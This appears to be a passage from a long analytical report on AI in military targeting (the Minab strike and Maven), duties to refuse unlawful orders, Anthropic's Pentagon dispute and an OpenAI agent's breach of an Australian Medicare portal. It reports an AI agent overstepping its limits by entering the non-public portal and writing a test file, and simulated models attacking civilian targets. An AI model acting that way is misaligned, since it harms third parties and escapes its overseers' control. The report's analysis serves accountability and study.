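Reports differ on what the planners could see. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a finding that they used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the pitch, which was visible a year earlier, so the images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests, or nobody may have recognised what they showed.

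They also differ on whether anyone had been warned. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the reviews, according to The New Indian Express. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their claim that this contributed directly to the strike. Both accounts could be true, because people who feel sure of a target may dismiss a reminder to check it. The difference matters for criminal liability, because an officer who had no reason to doubt the record made an honest mistake, while one who knew it needed checking and approved the strike anyway risked other people's lives.

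### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the targets in parallel and had begun in the days before the attack, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent examining each one. But officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

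A specialist in protecting civilians had also become less likely to look at the list. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm by mapping where civilians live and work, estimating how many are likely to be present and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, cutting several by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

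If the team had three twelve-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people dividing the list would have about 22 minutes for each target, and one person working alone would have about two.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, so skipping one did not in itself break a rule. It's unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but current and former officials told Allam that the earlier policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year.

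A review released in May by the Defense Department's inspector general gives some support to this part of the story. The inspector general found that the civilian-harm programme had lost staff or had them reassigned, funding for its data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Whatever role Maven played, people cut the teams and set the timetable, and Congress can ask them to explain those decisions.

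### What Maven did and did not do

Staff entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The public evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was helping to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, so Maven may have affected how high the site ranked. But the military had recorded the site as an IRGC facility before anyone entered it into Maven.

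Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and they had a good case, since people had failed to correct the record for years. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has also said that humans retain final authority over what to attack and when.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg nevertheless thought that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why, though automation bias may be part of the reason. They were also mistaken about what the software was supposed to do. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and added that users often come to understand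 such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

This was a form of authority drift. A commander still held the power to approve the strike, but in practice the judgement that the building was military came from an old record. Some of the people who might have questioned that record assumed that the software would check it. Nobody had lawfully given Maven or Palantir the job of verifying targets.

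After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. The function has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with it. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but this does not show that Palantir had promised one before the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its own use of AI to verify intelligence.

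Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told a congressional hearing that AI can detect changes in imagery and help to verify intelligence. A program comparing pictures of Minab from 2013 and 2018 might well have detected a new wall and a football pitch. But such a program needs recent pictures, and staff need to know which targets it has not checked. Otherwise they could assume that every target has been checked, the same assumption that contributed to the strike.

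### Early evidence from Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines the early years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. The project trained programs to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. In December 2017, the military began using the programs in Iraq and Syria and introduced them at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia.

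Shabibi reports that civilian harm from US targeting increased after the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised civilian casualties even without AI. The analysis gives good reason to doubt claims that AI has made targeting safer, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the additional harm.

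Shabibi also recounts a case from Syria, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* for the software's role. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The passengers were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

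In that case, the software apparently identified a vehicle correctly, but somebody still had to judge whether the men inside were enemies. A more accurate detector would have found the same vehicle and might only have given the commander more people to attack.

### Why the directive on autonomous weapons may not apply

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, already requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders or operators use force. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

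A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people is semi-autonomous at most, and Maven is a decision-support system that does not fire weapons. The directive mentions software that cues or prioritises targets, but as a function of a weapon system. On a narrow reading, it does not cover a separate planning program that recommends a building as a target, even though a mistake at that stage can kill just as many people.

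Applying the directive to Maven might not have saved the school. Several people reviewed the target and a human approved it, so the department could argue that it had exercised an appropriate level of human judgement. The directive does not specify how much a reviewer must know or how long the review should take. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

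The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. His soldiers came across two men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Someone approving a list of coordinates cannot see the people there, as Ellison could, and has only what others have recorded about them.

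Extending the directive to all decision-support software would be hard, because the military also uses maps, databases and spreadsheets to plan attacks. A simpler rule would require a named person to confirm from recent evidence what a building is before anyone strikes it, whatever software the planners used. This rule would slow a campaign of 1,000 strikes in a day. In an emergency that delay could get people killed, but at Minab the United States chose when to begin its attack.

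Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made a more modest proposal. The Pentagon must already report civilian casualties to Congress each year, and she wants those reports to state whether AI was involved. Over time, this disclosure would provide some of the information that Shabibi lacked, though it would not prevent a mistake.

### What a commander would have had to know

The US Supreme Court considered command responsibility in 1946, when it refused to overturn the conviction of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military commission had sentenced to death over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets out a modern version for military commanders. Subordinates under the commander's effective control must have committed a crime. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances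 should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation and prosecution.

To convict a commander over Minab, a prosecutor would therefore need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. Someone who launches a missile at a school in the honest belief that it is a naval building has not intentionally attacked civilians. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran instead found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The finding covered both Minab and a strike on the city of Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school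 was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

That wording suggests recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. International law is unsettled on whether recklessness is enough for this kind of crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in cases about attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use, and the mission's report is not binding. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

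If a crime took place, the next issue is what the commander knew about it. The 2019 note would probably not be enough, because it was in a system that the planners did not use. That would change if a colleague had told the commander about the note. A commander who knew about the staff cuts and the rushed timetable would be aware that mistakes were more likely, but a general awareness of danger usually does not amount to having reason to know that particular subordinates are committing crimes.

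The alerts that CNN's sources described would be much stronger evidence. If an officer knew that staff were dismissing warnings to re-verify old intelligence and still sending the targets on for approval, the officer would have had a specific reason to stop the process and could have ordered new satellite pictures. A commander who personally told staff to ignore the warnings might be liable for that order, without any need to rely on command responsibility. Investigators would need to find out what the alerts contained, who saw them and who decided to override them.

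Relying on Maven could make all of this harder to prove. The doctrine concerns crimes by human subordinates, and software can't have a guilty state of mind. If staff sincerely believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, they were less likely to have knowingly taken a risk, even if the belief was careless. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander could not be liable for one. A court or disciplinary body could still ask what the commander had done to find out which checks the software made, and whether anyone had told the staff.

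Prosecution also needs a court with jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and the United States could veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to refer the case. US military courts have jurisdiction over their own personnel and can try the lesser offence of dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. That charge would probably fit the known facts better than a war crimes charge, at least for someone whose job included keeping the database up to date.

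Lawyers may need much longer than the public would like to settle these points. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public legal clarity immediately after an attack that kills civilians. In this case, much depends on what particular people knew at the time, and the evidence is in files the Pentagon has not released.

### The US response and Congress

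Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Four days after the strike, Hegseth told reporters that the military was investigating and that it never targets civilians. By then the military had opened a formal assessment. Under Pentagon instructions, that happens only after an initial finding that US forces may be culpable (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The press reported the preliminary finding that US forces were responsible on 11 March.

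President Trump initially blamed Iran without offering evidence. On 14 July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and WBOI reported in early October that the government had announced no compensation for the families.

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. In May, Cooper told Congress that he was committed to transparency. Officials later said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. However, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still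 going on.

Congress could force the Pentagon to release the report. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But neither provision was law by 17 November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's prospects as uncertain. The House provision would also leave some room for delay, because the 30 days would start only once the Pentagon considered the report complete.

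On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to refer a resolution impeaching Hegseth to committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. The resolution cited the cuts to civilian protection, but it also covered the decision to go to war without Congress, operations in Venezuela and the treatment of a senator, so the vote was not a judgement on Minab alone. Thomas Massie, who introduced the resolution, was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats. Hegseth called the effort a farce and said he had committed no impeachable offence.

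Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could try again, but removing an official requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Their control of the committees may be more useful, because committees can demand documents and question witnesses. They could ask who overrode the alerts, who left the civilian-harm team out of the planning and what the staff were told about Maven.

The military can also discipline people without proving a war crime. After US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military released a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. Press accounts of the Minab strike up to mid-November 2026 mention no such penalties, though the military may have imposed some without announcing them.

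## Unlawful orders when machines replace the people who could refuse them

An officer who read that the Minab school was a naval building had no obvious reason to refuse an order to strike it. But sometimes the person who receives an order can see that it is criminal. Orders from the top of a chain of command take effect only if subordinates carry them out, and the law forbids subordinates to carry out the worst of them. Replacing those subordinates with machines that always obey would remove this check.

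### The duty to refuse

US military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one takes the risk of being wrong. But a soldier on trial cannot use an order as an excuse if he knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. The Rome Statute has a similar rule for war crimes, under which subordinates can plead superior orders only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

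On 29 October 1956, at the start of the Suez war, Israeli commanders brought forward the night curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border and told the border police to shoot anyone found outdoors. Many villagers were still at work and had not heard about the change. At Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people on their way home, including women and children. Officers in other villages had received the same order but let latecomers through. In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the policemen, and Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it. All eight were free by 1960. The brigade commander who had imposed the curfew, Issachar Shadmi, received a token fine.

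The duty to refuse does not cover orders that are merely unwise, or orders whose illegality depends on facts the soldier cannot see. A soldier who refuses may be punished first and vindicated much later, if at all. Some people will also obey even a plainly criminal order, as happened at Kafr Qasim. Many more villagers might have died there if those who obeyed had been in charge everywhere.

### Twenty officers and twenty copies of one model

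Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the officers, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one copy refuses is only 10% if they all respond alike.

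Real officers are only partly independent. They share the same training, briefing and fear of punishment, and a leader who plans a crime can pick loyal people to carry it out. If there were a 50% chance that such pressures made all 20 officers decide alike, and they otherwise decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would fall to about 49%. But one officer's refusal may also embolden the rest.

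Copies of a model may respond differently to the same order, because their outputs vary somewhat at random and they may have different instructions. A military could also buy models from several companies. But models with similar training may share weaknesses, and someone who finds wording that makes one copy comply can try it on all the others.

The identical copies are a weaker check than the independent officers when one refusal is enough to stop the order, but a stronger one when many are needed. If each officer must pass the order to the next, one refusal blocks it. If each commands a separate unit, two refusals, the average in this example, still leave 18 units to carry it out. The chance that at least half of the 20 officers refuse is about seven in a million, whereas the copies would all refuse 10% of the time.

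A model that refused 99% of manifestly unlawful orders would be a better check than these officers in both situations. However, whoever controlled the model could lower that rate for all 20 copies at once, which nobody can do with 20 officers.

### Safeguards from nuclear command

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges describes an army as a network in which each level breaks a broad order into narrower ones. An order to take an island eventually becomes instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates or fire at a certain target. The network depends on people obeying, but their limited freedom to question, delay or refuse an order can stop a corrupt one from spreading.

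Torges argues that automation removes the freedom to refuse orders from the bottom of the chain of command upward. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace human pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then coordinate the others, and further machines could replace the levels above it. In the extreme case, one person gives orders to a fully automated force, and anyone who gained control of it would control everything, whether a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, or an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The danger grows well before then, because each person removed from the chain leaves fewer people whom someone seeking control would have to compromise.

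Nuclear states already have to control overwhelming force that is in the hands of a few people. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience, and a force of 1,000 armed drones can illustrate them:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Each drone could check a cryptographic signature, so that a hacker could not simply impersonate a general.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one failure can affect. If the drones were in ten groups with separate keys and different software, a stolen key would give the thief 100 drones rather than 1,000.
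- Soundness of command checks the orders themselves. A large attack might need the approval of two separate officials, or the drones might refuse orders that failed a narrow test such as legality.

According to Torges, leaders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control against outsiders and malfunctions. They often resist the third, which usually needs their agreement, because it limits what they can do themselves. Without the third, an authorised commander who plans a coup can give a genuine order, and containment will not stop him either if he holds the keys to all ten groups.

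Nuclear command is weakest on the third safeguard, at least in the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes US doctrine, which defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority "through established command lines". Crews follow two-person procedures, but no second official has to agree to the president's order. Protection against an unlawful order therefore depends heavily on the legal duty to refuse. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, but an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the directive has no mechanism to guarantee that anyone exercises it before the weapon acts.

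Leaders also have good reasons to dislike machines that can refuse orders. An enemy might learn how to trigger refusals and paralyse the force, and a system allowed to refuse might, if it had unintended aims, disobey a legitimate government. A test of whether an order is lawful would also miss some of the most valuable human judgements. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov discounted a missile alert because he knew the warning system was new and untested, and did not report it up the chain of command. No one had given him an unlawful order; he doubted the warning system and had enough time to do so.

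### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's ultimatum

If leaders will not limit themselves, the company that supplies their software might try to limit how they use it. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

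In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and some surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

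On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

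Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified the designation, was still negotiating with Amodei by email and wrote that "we are very close here".

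The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide in future cases.

### Opposite rulings under two statutes

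Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure before doing so. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The statute also did not authorise Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

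By then the government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said it could not impose sweeping penalties out of dislike for Anthropic's views.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was applying the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" rather than by an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and thought that Claude's training alone could constrain military operations.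 The majority also concluded that the Pentagon made the designation because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures in both cases. Lin held that this had harmed Anthropic, while the appeals court considered it harmless.

The majority's reasoning matters for any machine that might refuse an order. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this concern reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas had said at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk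 Label*).

The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic later resolved the problem. The government also cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Neither example involved an unlawful order. Still, the court let the Pentagon treat a model's capacity to refuse as grounds for excluding its maker, even though the law values a similar capacity in soldiers as a safeguard. Developers could reasonably conclude that models are easier to sell if they never refuse.

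Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this statute also requires malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

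For now, a permanent injunction blocks the designation that Lin reviewed, but the other remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

### A vendor's terms and an elected government

The government has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company over a clause in a contract. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Writing for the America First Policy Institute after Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when a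 critical system's supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan properly if a supplier may object halfway through an operation.

Michael alleged something close to this, that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But even a fixed term can be vague, and people may disagree during a war about whether a particular drone is "autonomous".

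The argument for Anthropic is strongest where no law covers the use. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location data, read public posts and search its own files. An analyst might need several days to combine these sources for one suspect, but a model could do it for every resident of a city. If no statute forbids combining them on that scale, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits it, and a restriction in the supplier's terms may be the only possible limit. Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can change it.

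Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the appeals court that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting any safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also considered the process a pretext because Hegseth announced the result before the required review.

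A contractual limit is still a weak substitute for a law. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have depended on officials to respect the limits or on somebody to reveal a breach. Hegseth also told the company that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised, so the Pentagon could take the work elsewhere. Both sides' arguments support legislation. Congress has the democratic authority that Anthropic lacks, and a statute could bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. Until Congress acts, it is reasonable for a company to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and for the government to buy from someone else. The designation went further by making other contractors stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

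### Building the duty to refuse into a machine

A different approach is to give the machine something like the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. In 2025 the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and examines the idea, explains that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency. A person who acts for someone else must still obey the law, partly so that employers cannot profit from harm by having others cause it. Employers could get around this rule by using AI agents that had no such obligation.

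O'Keefe and his colleagues want agents in high-stakes settings such as government to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A model would not need to understand procurement rules in detail to refuse to help cancel an election. But much of criminal law depends on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as *mens rea* do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. It also notes that some actions are harmless when one person does them but damaging at a machine's speed and scale. The city-wide surveillance described above may be one of them. If no law prohibited it, a law-following model would have no reason to refuse, so the proposal cannot replace the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

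Somebody also has to decide what the law means. If the model must follow the government's own lawyers, a leader can get a favourable opinion before giving the order, and the model no longer acts as a check. If the model relies on its training instead, the developer's reading of the constitution has considerable influence over the state, which revives the objection to vendors. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they are slow and often rule only after the event. A workable compromise would be for the model to follow settled court rulings, refuse only in clear cases, and send doubtful ones to a lawyer outside the commander's control.

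A model that can refuse orders will sometimes obey unlawful ones and refuse lawful ones. Suppose a military gives a model 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. The model refuses nine of the ten, but also refuses 1% of the lawful orders, or about 100. More than nine in ten of its refusals would then be mistakes, even though it handled 99% of the orders correctly. Some of those mistakes might leave soldiers without help under fire. Commanders would soon learn to override the model, and might then override one of the nine correct refusals.

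The risk that a model will refuse a lawful order is a good reason to copy the high threshold of "manifestly unlawful". It is also a good reason to let a named person override a refusal after giving written reasons, which would give an investigator somebody to question. But carrying out an unlawful order is harder to repair than refusing a lawful one. A commander could also get round the model's check by giving it false facts.

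### How language models chose targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides some evidence on whether language models follow the law of war without special preparation. The study ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played nations in conflict and chose actions from a fixed list over many turns. Another part of the simulation modelled the world around them.

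Drinkall measured how often the models chose civilian targets, which the legal principle of distinction forbids, and how often they chose "dual-use" targets, which have both civilian and military functions. Drinkall also measured how much harm each model would tolerate, using the value the simulation assigned for likely civilian casualties.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes and a casualty value of 17.6. Across the experiment, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones, so a short test would have missed some of the worst behaviour. Because the models differ, a military choosing a supplier is also partly deciding how much legal risk to accept.

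These were publicly available models, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may do better or worse. The experiment compared the models only with one another, so it can't show whether human officers would have chosen more lawfully in the same simulation.

It also tested a different skill from refusal, because the models chose their own targets, whereas a soldier at Kafr Qasim had to decide whether to disobey an order. A test of refusal would give a model explicit orders, some lawful and some manifestly unlawful, and count how often it refused the lawful ones and obeyed the unlawful ones. It would also need to run many copies of the model under different instructions to see whether they ever disagree.

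## An AI agent's unauthorised entry into an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, got past the restrictions on an Australian government website while doing an ordinary research task that OpenAI had set. No employee had told it to enter the non-public part of the site, and no official had agreed to let it in. A soldier's duty to refuse matters only when somebody gives an unlawful order, and nobody had given the agent one.

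The agent's entry into the portal may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to a Reuters assessment cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The agent did little damage. But the government learned of the entry only because OpenAI reported it, and by November the police had not opened an investigation.

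### The task and the files

Services Australia, which ran Robodebt under its former name, also administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Its Medicare statistics portal gave researchers overall figures, such as billing rates and the cost and use of medicines. The portal held no records of individual patients.

The agent had to research medical spending for an internal OpenAI test in which models looked up facts about Australia. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, and many reports give that date.

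The agent accessed unpublished aggregate statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings. It also wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. But Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the material the model retrieved, and does not explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy needs to be resolved because stolen login details could give access to other systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the agency's network, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia has since shut the portal permanently.

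The entry was closer to trespass than to authority drift. Only the government agency could decide who read those files, so OpenAI could not have authorised the agent to read them.

### Ninety-two days

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show that the prime minister's office first heard of the entry about 92 days after it happened.

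OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the technology company Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have looked. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman at least knew what to ask about. A government that depends on developers to disclose such incidents will hear only about those the developers look for and find.

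OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is sensible, since false alarms waste time. But Services Australia found that the weakness in the portal was still there in mid-September, so OpenAI knew for about a month of a weakness that other people could have used.

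During that month, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in person. Neither man raised the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. A developer that controls when a breach is disclosed can decide how to describe events before outsiders ask questions.

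OpenAI finally sent the email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later. The inbox was reasonable for an outside researcher reporting a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had used one. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that such reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points. A legal duty to report would therefore need to name a recipient as well as a deadline.

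Services Australia caused further delays. Its security staff began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. That day the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Even a strict reporting duty on AI companies would not have shortened those nine days, because the government already had the information. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

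### What the offence of unauthorised access requires

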